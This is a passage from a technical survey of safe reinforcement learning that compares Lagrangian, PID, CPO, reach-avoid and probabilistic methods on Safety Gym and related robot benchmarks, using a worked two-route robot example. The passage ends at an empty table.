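| 1 | 0 | 0.729 | Short | +1.5 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.579 | Short | +1.5 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.429 | Detour | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.479 | Short | +1.5 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.329 | Detour | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0.175 | 0.379 | Detour | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.150 | 0.429 | Detour | −0.5 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.479 | Short | +1.5 |

From round 4, the pattern of one short route and three detours repeats every four rounds. Over many rounds, the robot takes the short route a quarter of the time and its average cost is 0.5, as in the best constrained policy. But no single round produces that policy. A designer who stopped after round 8 would deploy a robot that incurs four times its budgeted cost on every trip.

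A neural network changes its behaviour more gradually than this robot, but the swings remain. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found that the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. The multiplier adds up past amounts over the budget, so it keeps rising until the cost falls back to the budget, and by then it is too high. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related delay at the start. A multiplier at zero stays there until the average cost exceeds the budget, so the correction begins only after a violation, and slow cost estimates delay it further.

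Stooke and colleagues addressed this with a PID controller, a method from control engineering. It sets the multiplier from three quantities, each with a weight the designer chooses: the current excess of cost over budget, the accumulated excess, and the rate at which the cost is rising. The plain method uses only the accumulated excess. The other two terms let the multiplier respond at once to a jump in cost and fall as soon as the cost does. In their experiments, this reduced violations and made the results less sensitive to the other settings.

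Achiam and others introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in 2017. At each update, CPO uses linear approximations to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect the return and the cost. It then picks the change that most improves the predicted return while keeping the predicted cost within the budget and the new policy close to the old one. Solving this problem yields a new penalty at each update, rather than carrying a multiplier over from the previous one. In principle, the policy stays close to meeting the budget throughout training, but this guarantee depends on the accuracy of the approximations.

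### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to compare such methods. Its three simulated robots are Point, which turns and drives on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each robot can attempt three tasks: reaching a goal area, pressing the correct button, and pushing a box into a goal area. Reaching a target does not end the episode, which always lasts 1,000 steps.

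The hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can enter, but doing so incurs a cost. The robot should also avoid fragile vases, rigid pillars, moving objects called gremlins and the wrong buttons. The default cost is an indicator, and the benchmark tasks use shaped rewards. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe path. Each combination of robot and task has two versions with unsafe elements, one sparse and one crowded, which makes 18 constrained environments.

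The main experiments, published in 2019, set a budget of 25 per episode. They tested TRPO and PPO, two standard learning algorithms that limit how much the policy changes in one update, and a Lagrangian version of each. The scores below are averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that PPO, which ignored the cost, scores 1 on every measure. Violation is how far the final cost exceeds the budget, so zero means the agent kept within it.

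| Algorithm, from least to most violation | Violation | Return | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.331 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.24 | 0.245 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.784 | 0.646 |
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.132 | 1.094 | 1.004 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the budget but gave up most of the return, while CPO kept most of the return but removed less than half of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the budget below every agent that meets it, so by their rule CPO did badly. This result contradicted the original CPO paper, which Achiam also co-wrote. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's poor result to approximation errors and inferred that the new environments were harder than the earlier ones.

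The average returns are low in large part because of Doggo. PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.348 with Point and 0.373 with Car, but 0.0 with Doggo. Unconstrained PPO taught Doggo to walk and complete tasks, so the difficulty was learning to walk under the constraint. Each result comes from three training runs with hand-tuned settings, and Ray and colleagues warn that the tuning may not show each method at its best.

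### What later benchmarks changed

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on supported software because the package Safety Gym relied on had stopped receiving updates. It added a racing car, a four-legged "ant", and tasks with speed limits, camera-only observations or several agents. It also adjusted the Point and Car robots to reduce shaking, so its scores are not directly comparable with Safety Gym's.

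Their results again favour the Lagrangian approach over CPO in navigation, but by a smaller margin. PPO-Lagrangian ended within the budget in 14 of the 20 navigation tasks, and CPO in 8. CPO met the budget in all six speed-limit tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian in five. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with a wider range of robots, also found Lagrangian methods the safest overall, while methods like CPO kept their reward but were less safe.

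Results also depend on the software implementation. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of CPO on the task in which Point must reach a goal. Their returns ranged from 0.28 to 0.81 times PPO's, and their costs from 1.10 to 2.05 times the budget. Differences this large between implementations of one algorithm make small differences between algorithms hard to interpret.

Newer methods are designed to avoid some of these difficulties. CRPO, which is included in the *CRAX* benchmark (2026), has no multiplier. It takes a step to improve the reward when the estimated cost is within the budget and a step to reduce the cost otherwise. P3O raises a penalty weight while the agent violates the constraint. *CRAX* still uses a budget of 25, which has been in use since 2019 although there is no theoretical reason to prefer it.

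### How much depends on the multiplier

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested the claim that nobody can guess the right penalty in advance. They trained the Point robot on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 25 fixed multipliers per task and ten training runs for each multiplier. The best multiplier was the one whose final cost matched the budget of 25. It differed between tasks, and return fell quickly at larger values. The best multiplier rose with task difficulty but dropped on the hardest task, so difficulty did not reliably predict it. Part of this variation may come from differences in reward scale, because Spoor and colleagues did not rescale rewards between tasks.

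The self-adjusting multiplier matched the best fixed value on two tasks and earned a higher return on the other two. This supports Ray and colleagues on the first point, since one run with a self-adjusting multiplier can replace a search over fixed ones.

However, the study undercuts their argument about safety during training. With an automatic multiplier, the agent pursued reward first and came back towards the budget later, whereas with the best fixed multiplier it behaved more cautiously throughout. This is partly because Spoor and colleagues started the automatic multiplier at 0.001, so the agent faced almost no penalty at first and had to exceed the budget before it learned to stay within it. The example code in *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for SafePO, the algorithm library released with Safety-Gymnasium, uses the same starting value.

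Spoor and colleagues also compared the plain update with a PID version that left out the rate-of-change term. The table gives the best return each achieved within the budget, and the share of training steps spent over the budget after first reaching it.

| Task | Plain: best return | Plain: over budget | PID: best return | PID: over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
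| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | Never met the budget | n/a |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

If a method settles with its cost right at the budget, ordinary fluctuations will take it over about half the time, so figures near 50% are unsurprising. The PID version was much better on Circle and Push but worse on the other two. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of the PID weights, so a better setting might have helped on Goal, but finding it would mean tuning again. *LOCU* (2026) found the same sensitivity with several constraints at once, where only a narrow range of weights kept the costs steadily near their budgets.

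As Spoor and colleagues varied the budget, return and cost moved together along an almost straight line. The two-route robot shows the same pattern, with a return of 0.478 plus 0.125 for each hazard step in the budget, up to a budget of 2. A straight line also makes a fixed multiplier hard to set because, as with the agent that could gamble, no fixed value reliably produces a mixture of the two routes.

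### Choosing a budget people can understand

A budget is useful only if the designer knows what value to set. Roy and colleagues point out that some researchers first train an unconstrained agent to see what costs are typical, then pick a budget from that range. They instead recommend indicator costs, which are 1 when the agent is in the hazard and 0 otherwise. The average cost per step is then the share of time the agent spends in the hazard. A budget of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps limits that share to 2.5%, which a designer can judge without training an agent first.

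With an absorbing goal, a limit on the rate of hazard steps can be misleading because the length of the episode is no longer fixed. The short route has 2 of its 4 moves in the hazard, a rate of 50%. If the robot wasted 16 moves outside the hazard before setting off, the rate would drop to 10% with the same two hazard steps. Delaying like this doesn't help the robot meet a limit on the total number of hazard steps.

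Roy and colleagues also found that automatic multipliers can fail when there are many constraints. With five at once, their agent learned to satisfy all of them but never to reach the goal, because every move towards it risked breaking a constraint. They solved this with a success constraint, which required the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. When the agent fell short, the multiplier on this constraint grew, and the agent tried policies that broke the other constraints until it found one that satisfied them all. The agent learned much faster when they also applied that multiplier to the main reward, which included a bonus for progress, because success alone was too rare a signal.

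The multipliers also needed a limit. In one test, Roy and colleagues imposed an impossible constraint, never touching the ground, for most of the training and then replaced it with a feasible one. By then the ordinary multiplier had grown so large that learning collapsed. They prevented the collapse by scaling the weights on the reward and the constraints to add up to one, which lets a constraint dominate without making the updates larger. An impossible budget is therefore a practical problem as well as a mathematical one, and a designer may not know in advance that no policy can meet it.

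### Average budgets and rare disasters

Expected cost is an average, so very different behaviours can have the same expected cost. A Safety Gym agent with a budget of 25 would meet it exactly by spending 25 steps in a hazard in every episode, or by avoiding hazards in 39 of every 40 episodes and spending all 1,000 steps of the other episode in one.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that a budget on total cost treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. They propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. Two paths in their example have similar total costs, but one stays in the hazard for up to 8 steps in a row and the other for at most 3. They consider the short visits less harmful and more useful for learning, because the agent learns from them where the boundary lies.

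Experiments suggest that reducing the average cost can make the worst episodes worse. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs during training on a task in which the Car robot must reach a goal. A learner that ignored the cost averaged 19.9 per episode, and the worst 1% of its episodes had costs of at least 68. The PID method lowered the average to 13.7, but its worst 1% had costs of at least 83. CPO lowered the average to 16.8, and its worst 1% had costs of at least 73.

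One reply is to keep the budget but apply it to something other than the average cost. Ray and colleagues note that the framework also lets a designer limit the probability that the total cost exceeds some amount, or the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of episodes. Suppose the two-route robot's budget of 0.5 applies to the worst tenth of its episodes. If it takes the short route with a probability q of at most 0.1, the average cost over that tenth is 2q/0.1, so q can be no higher than 0.025. The robot now crosses the hazard on one trip in 40 instead of one in four, and its return falls from 0.541 to 0.485.

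In the *Saute RL* experiment, a Lagrangian method with a CVaR constraint had an average cost of 1.0. At least 90% of its episodes had zero cost, but the worst 1% each had a cost of at least 39. *Saute RL* proposes a method that adds the remaining budget to the agent's state and aims to meet the budget in practically every episode. This method had an average cost of 0.22, and at least 99% of its episodes had zero cost. Its task return was 2.81, only about 5% below the 2.96 of the learner that ignored the cost.

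## The view that reaching the goal and avoiding the hazard are both requirements

A budget of zero forbids the robot to enter the hazard, but reaching the goal is only rewarded, not required, so the robot can meet the budget by never leaving the start. Roy and colleagues had a similar problem with five constraints and solved it by making success a constraint too. The third view also makes reaching the goal a requirement, so anything else, such as speed or energy use, matters only among policies that reach the goal without entering the hazard.

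### Why neither requirement should be a sum

When rewards and penalties are summed, later gains can make up for an earlier violation. With a penalty of 0.1 per hazard step, the two-route robot's short route is still worth 0.729 − 0.171 = 0.558, more than the detour's 0.478, so the robot drives through the hazard. For some harms this trade-off makes no sense. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface. If the robot lets go too early, the glass may break, and nothing the robot does later will repair it.

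Rewarding arrival causes a different problem, because the reward is traded off against the cost of getting there. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) illustrates this with an agent that starts at A or B with equal probability and makes one choice.

| Start | Choice | Result | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | Goal 1 | 10 | 10 |
| A | Right | Goal 2 | 20 | 20 |
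| B | Left | Goal 3 | 20 | 30 |
| B | Right | Dead end | 0 | 0 |

The agent should go left from both starts, which always reaches a goal at the lowest average cost, 20. Suppose the designer subtracts w times the cost from the reward. The agent then goes left from A only if w is above 1, and left from B only if w is below 2/3, so no weight works. A budget of 20 fails too. The agent earns most by going right from A and going left from B two-thirds of the time, for an average reward of 16.7 against 15 for the right policy. (The paper prints 23.33, having left out a factor of one half.)

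The weights fail in this example because goal 2 gives twice the reward of goal 1, so the example is weaker evidence than it seems. If every goal gave a reward of 20, any positive weight below 2/3 would produce the right policy. So and colleagues accept that other rewards would work but argue that choosing them requires knowing the best policy in advance. But if the rewards are equal, knowing an upper limit on the cost of reaching a goal would be enough.

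Discounting brings the difficulty back, however, because it favours faster routes over ones with lower hazard costs. Raising the goal reward to ensure that the agent reaches the goal also strengthens this preference for speed.

### Scoring a path by its worst and best moments

The alternative to a sum comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a part of control theory used to find the states from which a system can reach a target or stay out of an unsafe set. Classical methods divide the state space into a grid and are usually limited to four or five dimensions, according to *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026). Reinforcement learning can estimate the same quantities for larger systems.

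Researchers usually assign positive values to unsafe states and negative values to safe ones. Let h(x) be the negated safety margin of state x, so it is positive inside the hazard. Let g(x) be the target margin, which is negative inside the target and positive outside. If the agent only has to avoid the hazard, a path's score is the largest value of h along it. A path with a score of zero or less never enters the hazard.

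A reach-avoid path also needs a moment of success. For each time T, take the larger of the target margin at T and the worst h up to T. The score is the smallest of these numbers:

score = min over T of max{ g(x_T), max over t ≤ T of h(x_t) }

The score is zero or less exactly when the agent is in the target at some moment and has not entered the hazard by then.

Suppose the two-route robot's goal has a target margin of −0.2. The short route could then have these values:

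| After move | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h, positive in the hazard | −1.5 | −0.7 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| g, negative in the target | +3.0 | +2.2 | +1.4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Worst h so far | −1.5 | −0.7 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Larger of g and worst h so far | +3.0 | +2.2 | +1.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 |

The smallest number in the last row is +0.1, which comes from the short route's deepest point in the disc. Because it is positive, the short route fails. On the detour, h never rises above −0.5 and the target margin on arrival is −0.2, so the detour scores −0.2 and succeeds.

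Neither score depends on the number of moves. A detour of 80 moves would also score −0.2, and a short route with 20 hazard steps at the same depth would still score +0.1. Staying farther from the hazard wouldn't improve the detour's score, because the target margin is the larger of the two numbers.

An agent can learn this score one step at a time, much as it learns a return. If x′ is the state that follows x, then

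V(x) = max{ h(x), min{ g(x), V(x′) } }.

On the short route, the goal has a value of −0.2. One move earlier, the robot is in the hazard, so the value is max{0.1, min{0.6, −0.2}} = 0.1. Every earlier position, including the start, also has a value of 0.1, since none of them is in the target. An agent that can choose its actions picks the one with the lowest V(x′).

### Why learning needs a discount

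Like the undiscounted Bellman equation, this recursion can have false solutions. If a robot circles forever through states where h is −1 and g is 2, it never reaches the target, so its true score is 2. But every number between −1 and 2 also satisfies the recursion. For example, −0.5 would mean success, and it is a solution because max{−1, min{2, −0.5}} is −0.5.

Fisac and others introduced a discount for problems of pure avoidance in 2019, and Hsu and others extended it to reach-avoid problems in 2021:

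V(x) = (1 − γ) max{ h(x), g(x) } + γ max{ h(x), min{ g(x), V(x′) } }

One can read this as a chance of 1 − γ that the episode stops now and the agent is judged on its current state. If the estimate of V(x′) changes by one unit, the right-hand side changes by at most γ. The update is therefore a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of estimates closer together, and repeating it converges on a single solution. For the circling robot, that solution is now 2.

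The discount can also make a success look like a failure. Suppose the target margin on the detour falls from 3.0 to −0.2 in eight equal steps. The early states are so far from the target that a discount factor of 0.9 gives the start a value of about +0.95, which wrongly indicates failure. With a factor of 0.99, the value is about −0.06, which is correctly negative.

For a closely related value, So and colleagues prove that the value of a successful path stays negative if γ^T/(1 − γ^T) exceeds G/ε. Here T is the length of the longest episode, G is the largest value of g, and ε is how far g is below zero in the goal. They make ε large by setting g to −300 everywhere in the goal.

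### Limits on every state

A designer can also keep the reward as the objective and require only that the hazard cost stay within a limit at every step. Using a separate constraint for each step quickly becomes computationally demanding in long episodes, so Zhao and colleagues instead constrain the highest cost in the episode, using a method called SCPO. They add the highest cost so far to the agent's state and count only increases in it. On the short route, the costs by depth are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the increases are 0, 0.1, 0 and 0. The increases add up to 0.1, the highest cost, whereas the costs add up to 0.2. Because the highest cost is now expressed as a sum, an algorithm like CPO can constrain it.

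Zhao and colleagues tested this on simulated robots from a point mass to a humanoid, in tasks that ended when the robot reached its goal. They set the cost limit to zero for every method. SCPO reached near-zero cost with little loss of reward in most tasks, while CPO, a Lagrangian method and several others did not. On the humanoid, however, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per episode than several rivals, because the robot took long detours around the hazards, so someone who cares about harm per trip would prefer one of those rivals.

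They also warn that their guarantee holds only in expectation, so violations remain possible in use. This matters less when the limit is zero, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is practically always zero. The remaining violations came from approximation. On one task with the point robot, the expected highest cost was between 0.01 and 0.05 during training.

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) argues against learning the worst violation directly. If a robot will hit a wall hard at the end of its path, avoiding three smaller bumps on the way doesn't improve its score. It can also add any number of violations smaller than the worst one without lowering its score.

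Their method, RESPO, learns two other quantities: the discounted total cost and the probability p of any future violation. In the hazard, p is 1, and elsewhere it equals its expected value at the next state. RESPO uses p to weight its two aims, so the agent maximises reward while keeping its future cost at zero where p is close to 0, and minimises the total cost where p is close to 1.

RESPO had the best balance of reward and cost across the paper's tests. In a button-pressing task, an earlier method based on the worst violation earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. A Lagrangian method with a violation budget of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward. RESPO treats the goal as a source of reward, so it makes only avoidance a requirement.

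### Reaching the goal at the lowest cost

So and colleagues make both conditions requirements and then minimise a separate cost, such as energy. Their method, RC-PPO, adds two numbers to the agent's state:

- A flag is −1 until the agent enters the hazard and +1 for ever after.
- An allowance starts at a chosen amount and falls by the cost of each move.

The agent succeeds if it is ever in the target while the flag is −1 and the allowance is at least zero. This makes avoiding the hazard and limiting cost part of a single reaching problem. If each move costs 1, the two-route robot needs an allowance of at least 8, because the short route changes the flag and the detour takes 8 moves. The smallest allowance that permits success is the lowest cost of meeting both requirements.

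Training starts each episode with a random allowance, so that one network learns how to act with any allowance. RC-PPO then fixes the policy to its most probable actions and adjusts the value estimates to match. For each state, it searches for the smallest allowance whose value is still zero or less. This is like a separate budget for every starting state, calculated instead of chosen by the designer.

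They compared RC-PPO with reward-based methods on six simulated tasks. When the other methods received a reward only at the goal, they rarely reached it. With reward shaping, the best of them reached it about as often as RC-PPO, but RC-PPO's costs were up to 57% lower. In one task, a weak motor must swing a pendulum upright. This task has no hazard, so it tests only the claim about cost. RC-PPO rocked the pendulum back and forth to build up energy, which took longer but lowered the cost to 35.3, compared with 92.0 for RESPO and 97.7 for PPO with a small fixed weight on cost. All three methods succeeded every time.

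The comparison with budget-based methods may be unfair, because So and colleagues set the three budgets at RC-PPO's own average cost, a third of it and a tenth of it, and the smaller two may have been impossible to meet. RESPO's reported results all use the middle budget. A better test is their search over many combinations of goal reward, penalty and cost weight for PPO. RC-PPO did better than every trade-off between cost and success that this search found. Since the search included goal rewards as high as 20,000, the result suggests that weighted rewards are hard to use in practice even when they could in principle express the task.

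### When success has a probability

RC-PPO assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random and no policy is certain to succeed, the designer has to specify a minimum probability of success instead. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those with at least probability p of reaching the target without entering the hazard.

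A reach-avoid probability certificate is a quantity that an agent can learn and that never overstates the probability of reaching the target while avoiding the hazard. A simple certificate is 1 in the target, 0 in the hazard and, everywhere else, the discount factor γ times the expected next value. A success after T moves then counts as γ^T, so the certificate cannot exceed the true probability. It can be far too low, however. The two-route robot's eight-move detour always succeeds, but with γ = 0.9 its certificate is 0.9⁸ = 0.43. The agent also gets no signal until it first reaches the target by chance.

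Their alternative brings back the maximum and minimum:

V(x) = max{ h(x), min{ g(x), γ E[V(x′)] } }

E[V(x′)] is the expected value of the next state. The function h equals a constant M in the hazard and −M elsewhere. The function g equals −M in the target and is positive elsewhere, where it can vary with distance to give the agent a learning signal before it reaches the target. The update is a contraction because γ multiplies the next value. Whenever V(x) is negative, the probability of success is at least −V(x)/M.

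For the detour, this bound is again 0.43. Pan and colleagues therefore divide it by the average of γ^T over successful episodes, which gives the correct value, 1. The result is no longer a guaranteed bound, but their algorithm, RAPCPO, uses it.

The corrected figure can also be too low. Suppose the next move reaches the target with probability 0.7 and the hazard with probability 0.3. Then V is γ(−0.7M + 0.3M) = −0.4γM, and the corrected figure is 0.4. In this case it equals the probability of success minus the probability of failure, so a threshold of 0.5 requires a true success rate of 75%. This may help explain why the experiments had success rates of about 80% to 94% with a threshold of only 0.5. Pan and colleagues attribute these rates to the way they combine the updates for cost and success.

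With equal training, RAPCPO succeeded in 78% of episodes on a navigation task and 89% on an aircraft task, compared with 62% and 74% for RC-PPO. Both tasks are deterministic, which is the setting RC-PPO was designed for. On a hopping robot with random noise in its actions, RAPCPO succeeded in 94% of episodes, but only 32% when it used the simple certificate. Thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7 worked well on the robot. Higher thresholds raised costs sharply for little extra success, and at a threshold of zero the robot barely moved.

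In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) address the narrower problem of learning a finished policy's probability of success from each state, without a discount. Their method, PVF, runs the policy many times and trains a network on pairs of successive states. The network is trained to output 1 for a state in the target, 0 for a state in the hazard, and otherwise its own estimate for the next state. This is temporal-difference learning, in which later estimates correct earlier ones. The learning problem has a unique solution only if the agent is certain to reach the target or the hazard eventually, a condition the circling robot doesn't meet.

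The paper compares PVF with a method that assumes the worst possible disturbance at every step. In a one-dimensional example, the worst disturbance always keeps the system from the target, so the worst-case method marks every state outside the target as a failure, even though many of them have a high chance of success under ordinary noise. The larger tests ran the policy 4,000 times from each of 1,000 states per task to check whether it succeeded at least 99% of the time. On a drone race and a hopping robot, PVF usually missed fewer unsafe states and raised fewer false alarms. It was also much slower, taking about eight and a half hours for the hopper compared with six minutes for the worst-case method.

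The target mattered even for judging safety. When Fontanari and colleagues removed it and trained the network only on failures, the network classified every state of the hopper as unsafe, because without a target nothing in training raises the estimates above zero.

PVF then served as a shield. A fast policy controls the hopper until the predicted chance of success after the next step falls below 99%, and then a more cautious policy takes over. The table shows the average number of successes in 100 trials.

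| Largest disturbance | Fast policy alone | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 97.1 | 99.1 |
| 0.15 m/s, as in training | 90.8 | 97.2 |
| 0.20 m/s | 83.1 | 91.0 |

At the training level, the shield removed about two-thirds of the failures. The success rate was still below 99%, probably because the fast policy took the hopper into states that were rare in the training data.

### Temporal logic and what discounted rewards cannot express

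Reaching and avoiding are two of the simplest requirements a designer can write in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its operators include "always", "eventually" and "until". The two-route robot's task is "not in the hazard until at the goal". A longer specification might be "collect the parcel, then reach the gate, and never enter the disc while carrying the parcel". Learning methods usually translate such a formula into an automaton, a small machine that records how much of the task the agent has done, and add the automaton's state to the agent's own. RC-PPO similarly adds a flag to the agent's state to record whether a single event has happened.

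*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur et al., 2021) shows that the formula cannot in general be translated faithfully into discounted rewards, even if it requires only reaching a goal or only avoiding a hazard. A faithful translation would have to produce the right policies in every environment, with the rewards and discount factor chosen without knowing how likely each outcome is.

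Discounting can make an agent choose the action less likely to reach the goal. For example, one action reaches the goal on the first move half the time and otherwise leads to a harmless dead end, while another always reaches the goal, but on the eighth move. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the first action is worth 0.5 and the second 0.478, so the agent chooses the first. Likewise, if failure carries a penalty of 1, the agent prefers certain failure on the eighth move to an even chance of either failing on the first move or staying safe permanently.

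A discount factor of 0.99 corrects both choices, but they become wrong again if the eighth move becomes the seventieth. Adding a fixed reward or penalty to every step before arrival doesn't help either. If never arriving is worth D, then arriving on move k with reward r is worth D + γ^(k−1)(r − D), so the agent still ranks policies by their discounted chance of arriving. This is compatible with the proof by Massiani and colleagues that a large enough penalty exists, because the size of the penalty in their proof depends on the system.

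The problem comes from discounting. Hoshino and Nakahira show that an undiscounted sum of rewards can equal the reach-avoid probability exactly. They make both the target and the hazard absorbing, add the remaining time to the state, and give a reward of 1 only if the agent is in the target when time runs out. The average total is then the probability of success within the time limit, just as Geibel and Wysotzki's risk is a probability. No discount is needed, because every episode ends. Standard algorithms can maximise this sum, so the claim that success and safety cannot be expressed as a sum is too strong. However, if the designer also wants to save energy, adding an energy penalty to the same sum would bring back the trade-off that So and colleagues object to.

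### Starts from which no policy can succeed

A requirement gives an agent little guidance once the agent can no longer meet it. If the two-route robot starts inside the disc, every path fails. A score based on the worst moment might not distinguish a robot that leaves at once from one that stays at the same depth for an hour. RC-PPO has a related weakness, which So and colleagues acknowledge. It can give the same value to two policies that both miss the goal, even if only one of them is unsafe.

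RESPO minimises total cost from states where the agent cannot stay safe, which rewards leaving them quickly. Ganai and colleagues prove that, in deterministic systems with a discount factor close enough to 1, the policy that minimises this cost returns to a state from which it can stay safe, if any policy can get back to one.

Starts from which no policy can avoid the hazard can also spoil training. Suppose a designer wants a car to be safe in all weather and trains it only on the worst case. If that case is a snowstorm at a speed where no driver could avoid a crash, every policy fails equally and the car learns nothing about ordinary rain. In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore learn which starts can be made safe while training the policy.

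One safe run proves that an agent can stay safe from a given start, but a failed run may only mean that the policy is still poor. The method therefore keeps every start that has ever led to a safe run and trains a classifier on these together with recent results. Training then concentrates on starts that the agent has not yet solved and on solved ones where it has begun to fail. On a hopping robot that had to avoid falling through a gap, about a third of the training eventually went to starts near the gap, and the robot learned to recover there. Across the tests, the method covered over 50% more of the difficult starts than the best alternative.

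So and colleagues' method works only for deterministic systems, where a single safe run is enough to establish safety, and the practical version has no proof of convergence. Although they treat safety as a requirement, they train the agent with a single penalty of 1 when it first fails and then end the episode, because standard algorithms maximise sums of rewards.

### Margins and guarantees

To use reachability values, the designer has to supply a function for the hazard and another for the target, rather than just a yes-or-no label for each state. The score compares the two functions, so in a driving task it could compare metres from the kerb with an angle in a parking space. Changing the scale of either function doesn't change the sign of the exact score, but it affects how well a network learns, so the scales can need a lot of tuning. RC-PPO's target functions, for example, multiply the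 distance to the target by 100 in some tasks and divide it by 4 in the aircraft task.

A designer can do without margins. RC-PPO replaces the hazard's margin with its flag, and PVF only requires each state to be labeled as in the target, in the hazard or in neither. The agent then has less to learn from, as the drop from 94% to 32% on Pan and colleagues' hopping robot suggests.

A more serious objection is that learned values don't guarantee success. A path succeeds if its exact value is zero or less, but a network only estimates that value. Ganai et al. and Pan et al. prove that their algorithms converge to locally optimal policies under idealised conditions, but these policies may not meet the requirements.

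One reply is to test the finished policy. If it succeeds in all of 4,000 independent runs from the same start, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate from that start is below about 0.075%. No number of runs can show that the rate is zero, which is why Fontanari and colleagues tested for 99% success. This bound applies only to that start and the disturbances tested.

Another reply is to bound the network's error. For systems that change continuously under random noise, the true probability satisfies a known differential equation. Hoshino and Nakahira prove that if a smooth enough network nearly satisfies this equation and is nearly correct at the edges of the target and hazard, its estimate for a given policy is close to the true probability. Their proof requires a model of the system, and the noise must act in every direction. The bound also contains a constant that they do not calculate,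 so a designer cannot yet use it to calculate a failure rate.

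## Whether the cost should grow with distance into or near the hazard

A designer needs a number that marks the hazard, whether they subtract it from the reward, limit its sum or look only at its worst value. The simplest choice is the indicator cost. Some designers prefer a graded cost because they think going deeper does more harm. Others prefer it because they expect an agent to learn faster from a cost that changes gradually. Nearly all the evidence is about learning, and learning experiments can't settle how harm grows with depth, which depends on the hazard.

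### Six costs for two routes

Let d be the robot's distance from the hazard's centre after a move, and R the hazard's radius, which is 0.5 in the two-route example. The short route starts 2.0 from the centre, and its four moves end at distances of 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2. The detour has the same start and goal but never comes closer than 1.0 to the centre.

| Cost of one step | Formula | Short route | Detour |
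|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 1 if d < R, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Depth | max(0, R − d) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Depth as a share of the radius | max(0, 1 − d/R) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Indicator, radius tripled | 1 if d < 3R, otherwise 0 | 4 | At least 2 |
| Depth, radius tripled | max(0, 3R − d) | 2.8 | At least 0.8 |
| Approach | max(d_before − d_now, 0) | 1.6 | At least 1.0 |

With the indicator, a budget of 0.5 let the robot cross the hazard on one trip in four. If the designer switches to depth and keeps the same budget, the robot can cross on every trip, because a crossing now adds only 0.2 to the cost. The designer would have to cut the budget to 0.05 to restore the old behaviour. A designer using a penalty would have to raise it tenfold, from 0.147 per hazard step to 1.47 per unit of depth.

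The conversion is easy here only because both hazard steps are equally deep. In general, a depth budget of 0.5 allows one step at the centre, five steps at a depth of 0.1 or fifty at a depth of 0.01, so an agent can stay just inside the hazard's edge for many steps. A depth-based cost seems reasonable if the hazard is a hot lamp, but it is a poor model of a cliff.

Tripling the radius puts the goal, which is 1.2 from the centre, inside the disc, so every route to it incurs a cost. With a budget of zero, the robot could only stay at the start. The approach cost has the same effect because the goal is 0.8 closer to the hazard than the start is.

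With a budget of zero, the indicator and the plain depth cost allow the same policies, because both are zero only for a robot that stays out of the disc. If one of them gives better results at that budget, the learning algorithm must be responding to the shape of the cost.

### Why agents miss a limit of zero

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym with a cost limit of zero, and both still violated the limit after training had settled. With a limit of 0.5, both algorithms' average cost fell to about 0.5. The researchers observed that the cost oscillates around its limit. With a limit of zero, it can only oscillate upwards, so the average stays above the limit.

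*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) suggests a more basic reason, which is that agents trained with these methods must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them, as Ray and colleagues conceded. Once an agent stops entering the hazard, it gradually forgets the danger and starts entering again.

He and colleagues tried several remedies by hand, all with these two algorithms.

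| Change | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
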